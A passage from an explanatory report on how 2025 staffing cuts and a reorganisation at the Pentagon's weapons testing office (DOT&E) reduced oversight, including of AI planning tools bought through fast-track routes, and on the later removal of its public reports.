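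The cuts also ended contractor support, and testers lost access to a central store of test data for about two months, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Staffing has since partly recovered, and GAO counted 45 authorised posts in January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E judged that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, there were about 3.8 programmes for each authorised post, up from 2.1 before the cuts.

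Two of the changes matter for AI planning tools. Military Times reports that the office closed a directorate covering networked systems, space and missile defence, and another covering emerging technologies. It set up new units for cyber and space, and these grew faster than most other units. Only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track acquisition route were on the oversight list in February 2026. New software often comes through fast-track routes, and a planning tool bought as a commercial service might never be put on the list.

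GAO's evidence of increased risk comes largely from the office's remaining staff, who told auditors that they had more programmes to oversee and lacked expertise in some of them. They know the work best but also have an interest in a larger office. GAO identified no system that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught. This is only weakly reassuring, because the cuts are recent and such a fault might stay hidden for years.

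Henninger became director in March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. The office is reviewing its workforce, and its director told GAO of plans to give the deputies more senior posts. By May, the Pentagon had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing. The contents list of the House's 2027 defence bill on Bill Sponsor includes a section on the deputy directors. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

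By the end of July, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation, and they want the office to restore the old reports and resume publishing new ones (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The watchdog group POGO has archived copies (POGO, 2026). Those reports let outsiders check whether testers had warned of a fault before it appeared in service. For systems tested from now on, their ability to do this will depend on what the Pentagon chooses to release.
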